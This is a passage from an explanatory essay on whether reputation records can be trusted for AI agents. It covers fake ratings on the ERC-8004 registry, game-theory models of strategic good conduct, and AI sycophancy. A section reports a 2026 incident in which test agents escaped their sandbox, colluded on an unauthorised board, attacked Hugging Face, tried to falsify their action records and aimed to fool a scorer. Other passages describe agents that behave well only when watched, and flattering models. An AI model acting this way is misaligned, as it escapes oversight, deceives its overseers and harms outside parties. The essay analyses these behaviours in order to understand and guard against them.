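A new blockchain wallet usually can't post a rating until someone sends it currency for the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's wallet back to its first source of currency and flagged raters whose wallets shared a source, including across blockchains.

Two wallets that got their first money from the same source may still belong to different people. A cryptocurrency exchange sends money to thousands of unrelated customers, and a marketplace may pay its users' first fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but exchanges often pay customers from ordinary wallets, and the study doesn't mention excluding those. Some of the flagged raters may therefore be unconnected.

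The method also misses some coordinated raters. They can avoid detection by funding their wallets from several exchanges, and the method leaves out smart contracts, which excludes some suspicious cases. On Base, for example, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions. The flagged share could therefore be too high or too low.

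The raters' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than their funding. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on BSC. The wallets posted 6,295 of these in a single day and were almost certainly run by software. But 73% of the ratings were exactly 70, an odd score to choose for promoting an agent. A company that tested agents automatically from its own wallets could produce a similar pattern, and its ratings would be coordinated but not false.

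The effect on scores is also mixed. When Xiong and colleagues removed flagged raters' ratings from agents that also had unflagged ones, the median score change was -11 points on Ethereum, +9.1 on BSC and +0.2 on Base. Only Ethereum fits a general pattern of false praise. There, 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a listed service had ratings from flagged raters. Where these agents also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers chose the agents clients were most likely to hire. An honest testing company would also concentrate on agents with a service to test, but it would have no obvious reason to score them so much higher than other raters did.

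Ratings that declare a payment raise another doubt about the method. On Base, 770 ratings declared one, and 92.6% of them came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment is no sign of a genuine rating, since the registry never checks it. But they also traced the payments behind 669 ratings, and all but one had gone into the shared escrow account of a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol. The payments were real, though the escrow account hides which agent each one was for. The data don't show whether fakers attached real payments to false ratings or the method flagged ordinary customers because the marketplace had funded their wallets.

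The study therefore can't give the share of ratings that are lies. Some of its numbers also depend on how they were calculated. In another set of its figures, the shares of agents left without ratings are 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. Its firmest finding is that hardly any of the ratings can be checked, which is reason enough for the invoice firm not to rely on them.

### How many false ratings it takes

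Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and no rating can be higher than 100. To raise the average to a target t, a faker has to add

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 has a total of 800. To reach an average of 90 it needs 10 × 10/10, or ten more ratings of 100, which bring the total to 1,800 over twenty ratings. With a thousand existing ratings it would need a thousand more, so a long record offers some protection.

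Few agents have a long record. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. On all three blockchains, one more rating of 100 could raise the median rated agent's score to 90. Posting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base, so the 58 false ratings for the mediocre invoice agent would cost about $3.19 in fees on Ethereum and 16 cents on Base.

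The registry also accepts numbers far above 100 and far below zero, up to 1 followed by 38 zeros in either direction. A faker then needs only one rating, of size

(n + 1)t − nm.

For the agent with ten ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 190 would raise the average to 90 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190). A long record no longer protects an agent, because the faker can post a more extreme number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0.

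Honest raters can do similar damage by accident. On Base, nearly all of the 764 ratings above 100 recorded an agent's revenue, so a plain average would mix dollars with opinions. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" use both a five-point and a hundred-point scale, so four stars out of five looks like 4 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues also compared 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their Base scores ranged from 40 to 100, with almost no correlation between the two.

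Cheap fake ratings do harm only if somebody relies on them. The sums involved are small so far. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median had received 70 cents in total, which they point out is 259 times the cost of a false rating. But a faker doesn't gain an agent's whole revenue by changing its score, and the study doesn't show that anyone lost money through a false rating.

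### What the registry was meant to do

Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a draft of the specification, warns that Sybil attacks remain possible and can distort an average over all raters. It says the registry's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format, and expects other organisations to build reputation systems on top, for instance by rating the raters. The version now running requires anyone who requests an average to list the raters to include.

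Xiong and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against trusting the raw average, and the standard doesn't recommend trusting it either. But a delegator has to supply a list of honest raters, and few of the systems that were supposed to help find them have appeared. Helixa, one of the few, calculates its own score for agents on Base. Even a better calculation can't use evidence that raters never recorded, so the registry's design still limits what anyone can build on it.

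In the August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it. The later draft kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version now running has neither the rule nor the limit. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one group had asked for the authorisation rule to be removed, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks.

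Requiring clients to have an agent's authorisation before rating it would not prevent false praise, because a principal can authorise its own fake clients. The rule would stop a rival from slandering an agent it had never hired, but it would also give agents some control over who rates them, since they could turn away clients known for harsh reviews. Dropping the rule made both honest criticism and slander easier.

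Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper after the team replied. Their proposed changes are for a future version of the standard, and nobody has yet tested them together.

### Which defences would help

Xiong and colleagues would require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task. For a payment, the registry would have to confirm that the money went to the rated agent before the rating was left. This works better against false bad ratings than against false good ones. Suppose the invoice agent charges a dollar per job and the marketplace keeps 2%. The agent's principal can buy 58 jobs from it and get 58 verified good ratings for a net cost of $1.16, while a rival would spend four dollars to leave four bad ones. The requirement would also shut out people who use free agents, and it would need a way to link escrow payments to the agents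 that did the work.

Another recommendation is to replace the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out the extremes. If an agent has ten ratings of 95 and a rival adds a 0, the average drops to 86.4 but the median stays at 95. A median also makes one enormous rating harmless. It may do no better than a capped average against false praise that builds up over time. If an agent has ten ratings of 80, nine false ratings of 100 leave the median at 80, but a tenth raises it to 90 and an eleventh to 100. The average also takes ten false ratings to reach 90. Neither method protects an agent with only one or two ratings.

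One wallet on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, so a limit on each rater is an obvious improvement. It wouldn't have affected the operator with 80 wallets, because each wallet spread its ratings over ten agents. Xiong and colleagues therefore want a single limit to cover all wallets that share a funder or a verified identity. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to wallets that have the same funder as the owner. But if the registry relied on funders, thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange might have to share a single rater's influence. Verified identities avoid this problem, but somebody has to check them. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits a group of false identities to whatever trust honest agents have extended to it.

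Another possibility is to make false identities expensive. One participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion proposed that each agent should pay a deposit, so that creating ten thousand fake agents would require ten thousand deposits. A contributor to *ERC-8004* argued against building a single deposit scheme into the standard, because it wouldn't suit the wide range of jobs that agents do. Raters would also have to pay a deposit, since a wallet can currently rate agents on the registry without being registered as an agent.

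Many AI agents run on the same few models, so they can agree without anyone coordinating them. Zhang and colleagues designed MiniRep for groups of agents that answer the same question. It treats agents with the same underlying model as one "clone group" and doesn't count agreement within that group as independent evidence for an answer. It also limits the group's total influence before choosing whose answers to combine.

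Suppose six of ten agents share a model that makes a certain mistake, and the other four run on different models and answer correctly. The wrong answer wins a majority vote six to four. If the system counts the six as at most three votes, the correct answer wins four to three. This limit is reasonable even when all ten agents are honest, because six copies of the same mistake give little more information than one.

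Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on competition mathematics against seven kinds of attack, including some where malicious agents all submit the same wrong answer and others where they reach it by different arguments. They varied which models the agents used and which agents were malicious, and MiniRep beat every rival method in 84 of the 112 combinations. Without an attack, MiniRep answered 66.75% of the questions correctly, 7.5 percentage points more than the best rival. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the clone limit.

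The limit depends on knowing which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues assume a registry can provide this, and mention ERC-8004 as an example. But an agent's owner writes its ERC-8004 registration file, so an attacker could claim a different model for every copy. An attacker could also run agents on several different models and give them all the same dishonest instructions, and the limit would treat them as independent.

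## Can an untrustworthy agent build a good record?

Even if every rating is honest and the invoice agent can't change its name or model, a clean record can mislead the small firm, because an agent that means to steal may do a long run of honest work first. A strategic agent behaves well only when it expects to gain by doing so. While it is building trust, its record looks the same as a trustworthy agent's.

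### Imitation until near the end

Economists first worked this out using a model of shops. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes a chain store that faces one possible competitor in each of a series of towns. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain either starts a price war or shares the market. In any single town, the chain does best if the competitor stays away, but if the competitor opens a shop, the chain does better by sharing than by fighting.

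If everyone knows this, nobody fears a price war. The chain will share the last town because there is no later competitor to frighten. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, back to the first, as it did to earlier rounds when selfish donors knew which round was the last. Reinhard Selten, who set out the argument, found the conclusion paradoxical because common sense suggests that early price wars would scare off later competitors.

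Kreps and Wilson show that the common-sense result returns if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is a tough type that profits from price wars. An ordinary chain then fights early on so that competitors can't rule this out, and those who expect a fight stay away. If a competitor gains as much from a shared market as it loses in a price war, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain. Near the end, an ordinary chain starts giving in some of the time, and the first time it does, competitors learn that it isn't tough.

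Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get a similar result by assuming instead that competitors suspect the chain may simply follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. If competitors had no doubt about how the chain makes decisions, even a price war in every earlier town wouldn't change their forecast for the next one. Similarly, a strategic agent can pass for honest only if clients think that some agents really are honest.

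The reasoning carries over to the invoice agent. Suppose the firm hires it for 100 batches, thinks there is a 50% chance that it is honest, and needs a 90% chance of good conduct before trusting it with a batch. Suppose also that every batch offers the same temptation, and that the firm notices any theft and never uses the agent again. With n batches left, including the current one, a strategic agent behaves well for certain as long as

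the firm's belief that it is honest ≥ T^(n − 1),

where T is the firm's threshold. Since 0.9^7 is 0.48 and 0.9^6 is 0.53, the agent handles the first 93 batches perfectly and may start stealing in the last seven. If a cap on payments lowered the threshold to 0.5, it would wait until the last batch.

The temptation to cheat varies, and a strategic agent may not wait until the end to do it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes situations where someone gains by exploiting a reputation earned through reliable service. One example is an unusually large job from which the agent could steal more than its future earnings are worth.

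A record exposes untrustworthy agents that care too little about the future to keep up a pretence. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain store of this kind gives in at the first challenge. But they admit that their results depend heavily on the kind of doubt they assume, and they suspect that a clever choice of doubt could produce almost any behaviour. The theory explains how an untrustworthy agent can benefit from imitating a trustworthy one, but a marketplace can't use it to work out how many of its agents are doing so.

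### When clients see only results

In the 1982 models, everyone sees each move, but in practice clients usually see only results, which depend partly on luck. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under these conditions nobody can permanently maintain a reputation for conduct they would abandon if everyone knew their motives.

Suppose a careful agent has a bad batch 5% of the time and a lax one 10% of the time, and a client is 99% sure that her agent is careful. One bad batch halves the odds that it is careful, which lowers her confidence only to 98%. Because she is already so confident, the agent loses almost nothing by being lax once, so it is tempted to be lax again. But the effects of bad batches accumulate. Starting from 99%, her confidence falls to about 61% if 20 of 200 batches are bad, and to less than 3% if 40 of 400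 are.

This result is encouraging for clients, but it doesn't guarantee how soon they will find out. It also holds only if the agent's conduct affects something clients can see. An agent that cheats only where the results stay hidden could keep its good reputation.

Cripps and colleagues think lasting reputations need some process that keeps renewing people's doubts, such as a chance that the player's type changes. AI agents have such a process because their principals replace the models they run on. Each announced change gives clients a reason to watch closely again, and a lapse then harms the agent more.

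### What a thousand good tasks reveal

Suppose a client begins with the beliefs in the second column below and then watches the agent complete 1,000 tasks without failing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that careful agents never fail and that strategic agents never fail while someone is watching.

| Kind of agent | Belief before | Chance of 1,000 good tasks | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 60% | 1 | 85.7% |
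| Honest but fails 1% of tasks | 30% | 0.00004 | 0.002% |
| Strategic | 10% | 1 | 14.3% |

A careless agent would have a chance of only about 0.00004 (0.99 to the power 1,000) of producing this record, so the agent is almost certainly not careless. But an honest and careful agent and a strategic agent were both certain to produce it, so the odds of honest and careful against strategic stay at 6 to 1. The probability that the agent is strategic even rises a little, because ruling out carelessness makes each remaining type more likely.

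After a thousand good tasks, the client can be almost certain that the next watched task will go well. But if strategic agents always cheat when nobody is looking, the probability she should assign to an unwatched task going well falls from 89.7% to 85.7%. This is because the record almost rules out that the agent is careless, and a careless agent would have handled 99% of unwatched tasks properly. If her threshold for delegating is 88%, the record should make her stop giving this agent unwatched work.

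Only a task in which a strategic agent might have acted differently from an honest one can change the odds that an agent is honest. If strategic agents cheat half the time when they think nobody will check, each such task done honestly doubles those odds. Ten of them multiply the odds by about a thousand, far more than the thousand watched tasks did.

### Rare and expensive failures

Even if the client knew that her agent wasn't strategic, a clean record wouldn't rule out rare failures. An agent that fails a fraction f of its tasks at random has a (1 − f)^1000 chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. That chance is 5% when f is about 0.003. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, she can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or roughly three divided by the number of tasks. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of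 the same clean record.

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on the stakes. The invoice firm, with its threshold of 0.9, can accept a failure rate of up to 10%. If a bad batch could cost £1 million and a good one still saved only £20, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 50,000. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 150,000 clean tasks.

A good record is also informative only if the earlier tasks resemble the next one. If each task involves one invoice and one invoice in 500 is forged, 1,000 tasks include about two forgeries. Even if the agent caught both, the same calculation shows only that it misses fewer than 78% of forgeries. These figures also assume that clients notice failures, but a firm that pays a forged invoice may not find out for months.

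### Strategy, error and changed circumstances

When a record contains failures, the client has to work out what caused them. An agent that misreads invoices by mistake should do so about as often whether or not anyone checks, and its mistakes shouldn't consistently benefit anyone. If the cause is a change in circumstances, such as a bank altering its payment system, other agents should start failing at about the same time. Strategic failures are more likely where the gain is large and the checks are weak.

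A difference in error rates can suggest that an agent is cheating, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent mishandles 2% of the batches that clients check immediately and 8% of those they check months later. The agent may be cheating when it expects a delay, or clients may be putting off checking the complicated batches, on which an honest agent would also make more mistakes. The comparison is fair only if the batches are equally difficult.

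Bad luck can damage an honest agent's reputation. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study players who announce what they will do before they know whether they will be able to do it. They find that a player's reputation may fall on average even if the player keeps every promise it can.

Suppose a client is 90% sure that an agent is honest. Honest agents miss 5% of promised payment dates because of problems at the bank, and dishonest ones miss 20%. One missed date lowers her confidence to 69%. If she then learns that a bank outage made payment impossible that day, the missed date is no longer evidence about the agent's honesty, and her confidence should return to 90%. But the explanation should come from the bank, because a dishonest agent could offer the same excuse.

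### When an agent knows it is being judged

Good conduct in a test is weak evidence about real work if the agent can tell the two apart. Suppose a strategic agent recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in the rest. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is about 0.00004, so the testers would almost certainly catch it. But this assumes it overlooks tests at random. If every test has some feature that real work lacks, the agent may recognise them all, and then the testers would learn nothing from more tests of the same kind.

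An incident in July 2026 gives unusually detailed evidence of how agents reason about being judged. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

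The agents knew this was a test because their instructions explained what would make them fail. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed with answers they already had from a forbidden shortcut.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% managed to alter some entries, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, this happened only in small trials. The agents seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, which they apparently assumed the scorer wouldn't read. They adapted to the checks they thought were in place, even if those checks didn't exist.

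The incident shows that these agents can work out how someone will judge them and aim for a good result by dishonest means. A strategic agent would need the same ability in order to build a misleading record. But the incident isn't evidence that agents save their bad conduct for real work, because being in a test did not make these agents behave well.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it whatever their task. They had many more transcripts than were available for early accounts, which said the agents wanted to cheat on their own tasks. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. But many agents were already confident that their own tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that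 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, though they didn't plan this.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so ordinary error doesn't explain it. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. *Brief independent investigation* also describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

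An impossible task contributed to the attack by giving agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use.

Kreps and Wilson's chain store protects its reputation until it has few towns left to defend, and some of these agents faced a similar calculation. The group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's task. Recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their computing budget, and one argued that its target had nothing to lose because it had already spoiled its chance of passing. But the volunteers also gave up their prospects to help other agents, which a purely self-interested player would not do. A penalty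 on one agent's score would do little to deter agents like these.

Wijk and colleagues are cautious about their findings. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they identified in the attack. These reviewing agents often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, so their summaries may be too charitable. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse, or how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller investigations to answer both questions, which it accepts could take weeks or months.

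OpenAI's agents did not have a clean record before July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company traced the behaviour back more than two months and blamed failed alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as much as failed security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 4 July, the agents caused an outage in a shared system. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed the weakness the agents had exploited, and approved new tests on 7 July. The fix closed one route but gave OpenAI no reason to expect the agents to stop looking for others. Four days later, they attacked Hugging Face.

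## Does a good reputation show that an agent is ethical?

A good reputation can be accurate without showing that an agent is ethical. If every rating is honest and the agent always behaves the same way, whether or not anyone is watching, its reputation accurately predicts its behaviour. But whether that behaviour is good depends on what the raters reward. A reputation can also be misleading if ratings are faked or if the agent behaves well only while it is building trust.

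### Pleasing the rater

Suppose a candid adviser and a flattering one each collect 100 honest ratings. Clients like to hear that they are right, so 90 of them approve of the flatterer and only 70 approve of the candid adviser. The flatterer's Beta score is 0.89 and the candid adviser's is 0.70. A thousand more ratings would only make the community more confident in this ranking.

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. An update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had changed several parts of the training at once, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment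 was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. By Sunday 27 April it realised this was a mistake, and the next day it began restoring the old version. OpenAI was watching user feedback among other signals that weekend, so the feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. A public rating collects the same kind of judgement as a thumbs-up used in training, although the thumbs-up isn't a reputation because other users never see it.

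Later experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

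They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic version ended up about one point more confident that they had been right than those who talked to a more critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured what people intended to do and didn't follow up to see what they did.

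Whether people prefer a flattering AI depends a lot on the alternative. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), however, a balanced chatbot had an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that agreed with the user and 4.56 for one that disagreed.

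*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also reports that users gave an objective AI an average trust rating of 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version, and rated it lower on respect and satisfaction. But the two versions designed to be sycophantic were rated no higher than the ordinary one. Perhaps users don't want extra flattery, or the ordinary version already flattered them enough.

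Flattery can also reduce trust when people notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious, but more if they found it enthusiastic. Some of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complained that they could no longer trust its opinion of their work, although only about 1.3% of the discussions raised this problem. But most of the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) couldn't tell a sycophantic chatbot from another one, and they rated both highly. A developer who wants good ratings therefore has reason to make flattery harder to notice, as well as to remove it.

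A marketplace can improve its ratings by waiting a month and then asking clients whether the advice helped. If 80 of the candid adviser's clients say yes and 50 of the flatterer's do, the scores become 0.79 and 0.50, and the ranking reverses. After the rollback, OpenAI similarly said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But waiting helps only if clients find out how good the advice was. A man who doesn't apologise because an AI took his side may lose a friend and still believe the AI was right.

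### The honest mechanic

Even an adviser who wants to help can give bad advice to protect its reputation. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which concern for reputation destroys all the value of the service.

Their example is a car mechanic. Half of the cars he sees need a tune-up and half need a new engine, but only he can tell which. The motorist gains u from the right repair and loses w, which is larger than u, from the wrong one. An honest mechanic shares his customers' gains and losses, and wants more customers. A dishonest one replaces every engine. Later motorists can see which repairs he has made, but not whether the cars needed them.

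Suppose u is 10 and w is 20. An honest mechanic who always makes the right repair replaces half of the engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is dishonest. If motorists initially see a 1% chance that he is dishonest, seven replacements in a row raise it to 56%, and an eighth raises it to 72%. A motorist loses 5 on average by hiring a dishonest mechanic, so she will stop hiring once the probability passes 67%.

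By bad luck, an honest mechanic's first seven cars have all needed new engines, and the eighth does too. If he replaces the engine, he gains 10 today but nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he and the motorist each lose 20. But dishonest mechanics never do tune-ups, so he proves that he is honest and keeps his business. With a discount factor of d, the wrong repair is better for him when

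du/(1 − d) > u + w,

which, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, shows, means that d has to exceed (u + w)/(2u + w), or 0.75 here. At a discount factor of 0.95, his future business is worth 190, and he gives up only 30 today to keep it. In the earlier formulas, an agent that cared more about the future had more reason to be honest. Here it has more reason to make the wrong repair.

The eighth motorist can also work this out. Whatever is wrong with her car, she expects an honest mechanic to give it a tune-up and a dishonest one to replace the engine. Either way she loses 5 on average, so she doesn't hire him. Seven replacements are therefore enough to ruin the mechanic, so he has a reason to avoid the seventh. The seventh motorist then doesn't hire him either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first. Nobody hires him, although everyone is 99% sure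 that he is honest.

This version assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved his honesty. Without that assumption, the mechanic may get some work, but his average earnings still shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient. Real motorists do hire mechanics, so the model is better read as a description of a pressure than as a forecast.

An AI adviser could face the same pressure. Suppose it tells small firms whether to patch their payment software or replace it, and some rival advisers secretly earn a commission on replacements. Its public record lists its recommendations but doesn't show which were right. It has correctly recommended replacement seven times in a row, and the eighth firm's software also has a flaw that no patch can fix. If it recommends a patch anyway, it leaves the firm exposed to theft but improves its own reputation, because everyone sees that it isn't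 chasing commissions.

The obvious remedy is to let later customers see more. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, prove that their general version of the result doesn't apply when customers can observe the expert's conduct perfectly. In the mechanic's case, they would have to know what each car needed as well as what he did to it. Knowing only whether the car ran afterwards isn't enough if that information is even slightly unreliable. Deleting old records doesn't help much either. According to Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, the problem remains when records are kept for a long time, and motorists never learn enough to change their decisions when records are kept only briefly.

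A mechanic could also prove his honesty by giving the customer money, which the dishonest mechanics in the model never do. In the example, a gift of more than 5 would make him worth hiring even if he did nothing but tune-ups. But in practice, a dishonest adviser that earned large commissions could afford to make the same gift. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable when customers also have long-run goals, so a firm that plans to use the same adviser for years may do better than a series of one-time customers.

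The most useful result for AI is that the problem goes away if enough mechanics would make the right repair regardless of its effect on their reputations. With these payoffs, motorists will hire a mechanic if they think the chance that he is of this kind is more than one-third. A few such mechanics are not enough. Ely and colleagues show that when incorruptible and dishonest mechanics are both rare, the incorruptible ones have to be far more common than the dishonest ones. Reputation works in this market only if motorists have some other reason to believe that many mechanics don't put their reputations first.

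### Whose approval counts?

A reputation also depends on the standards of the community that awards it. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to gather berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the programs had trouble connecting it with the berries that caused it. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo and other programs punished those that did. When the researchers also made a harmless kind of berry taboo, the group did even better, because the extra rule gave the programs more practice at enforcement.

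A pointless norm can therefore be useful. But the researchers chose both taboos, and the programs learned which acts brought punishment without needing to learn why. They could probably have learned a cruel taboo in the same way. An agent could then earn a good reputation in its group by enforcing a rule that hurts people.

The people an agent hurts may have no say in its ratings. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Neighbours who breathe the exhaust would prefer a stricter inspector, but they aren't the customers. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person in the user's quarrel less often than the critical AI did, and only the user rated the advice.

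Suppose an AI agent screens tenants for landlords and turns away everyone from one poor district. The landlords get tenants who pay on time, so they give the agent top marks. A marketplace could let rejected applicants rate it too, but a single average might still hide the problem. With 90 ratings of 1 from landlords and 10 ratings of 0 from applicants, the average is 0.9, high enough to satisfy the invoice firm. Separate averages, 1 from landlords and 0 from applicants, would show that the agent treats the two groups differently.

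A bad rating doesn't prove an injustice. A rental applicant who forged his references will be just as angry as one whom the agent rejected because of his address. Somebody has to compare the refusals with a standard that the ratings can't supply, such as housing law. Some people affected by an agent's decisions can't complain at all, including small children and people not yet born.

Public criticism can improve a community's standards over time, and agents have some reason to heed it because it affects their reputation. But the first agent to defy a bad rule will usually lose reputation for it. If one screening agent treats applicants from the poor district fairly and the landlords dislike this, that agent will have a worse reputation than the agents that treat those applicants unfairly.

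### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to compare a just man whom everyone thinks wicked with a wicked man whom everyone thinks just, and to explain why anyone would choose to be the just one. He also tells the story of the ring of Gyges, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon uses the story to argue that people behave justly only because they fear the consequences of being unjust. Socrates answers that injustice is a disorder of the soul, so the wicked man is badly off however much others admire him.

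On this view, an AI agent that acts well to protect its reputation is merely prudent. The owner of the invoice firm might reply that she doesn't care, since her suppliers get the right sums either way. That is reasonable as long as the agent also pays them correctly when nobody could find out. But prudence keeps it honest only while the risk of getting caught is large enough, and the ring removes that risk. The agent's motive matters to her because it determines what the agent will do when circumstances change.

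Researchers can try something like the ring on software, as in ALIGN's games without gossip and McKee and colleagues' anonymous river-cleaning games. Cooperation largely failed in both, although ALIGN's prompts had told the agents to be selfish. Competition for partners may have given people a real preference for fairness, but these programs showed no sign of one. Passing such a test wouldn't prove good motives, because a simple program that can't detect an audience would pass without any motives.

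Some philosophers would still object to an agent that passed every test. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. He does what duty requires, but Kant gives him no moral credit for it. His motive is a reason not to admire him, but it gives his customers no reason to complain about the price. An agent's motive matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it only as far as it helps predict the agent's conduct. It would matter more to someone deciding whether the agent deserved praise or a say in setting the rules.

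### Should machines be moral at all?

Perhaps nobody should be trying to make machines ethical. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject the usual reasons for building machines that reason about right and wrong without human input. They point out that lawn mowers and lifts can hurt people, and that engineers deal with this by adding guards and sensors. A machine can also work in a morally serious setting without making moral decisions. Their example is Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the human operator.

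They also question the claim that moral machines would win the public's trust, because it doesn't specify what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, people need to be able to inspect it. If it is the designer, there should be a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, standards and certificates. They find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need morals because their behaviour is unpredictable and that people should trust them. They would call well-behaved machines "safe robots" and want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

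van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right about the label. A score of 0.98 for paying invoices is evidence about paying invoices, and a marketplace shouldn't let a seller advertise it as proof of good character. Their argument about unpredictability is weaker. They mention AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, whose designers may have no idea what move it will make next. Yet an amateur who plays against it can be almost certain of losing. Coleman's formula similarly requires a probability that the task will go well, and a delegator can estimate that without foreseeing each step. They could fairly answer that AlphaGo is predictable only within a game of Go, and an agent's record has the same limit.

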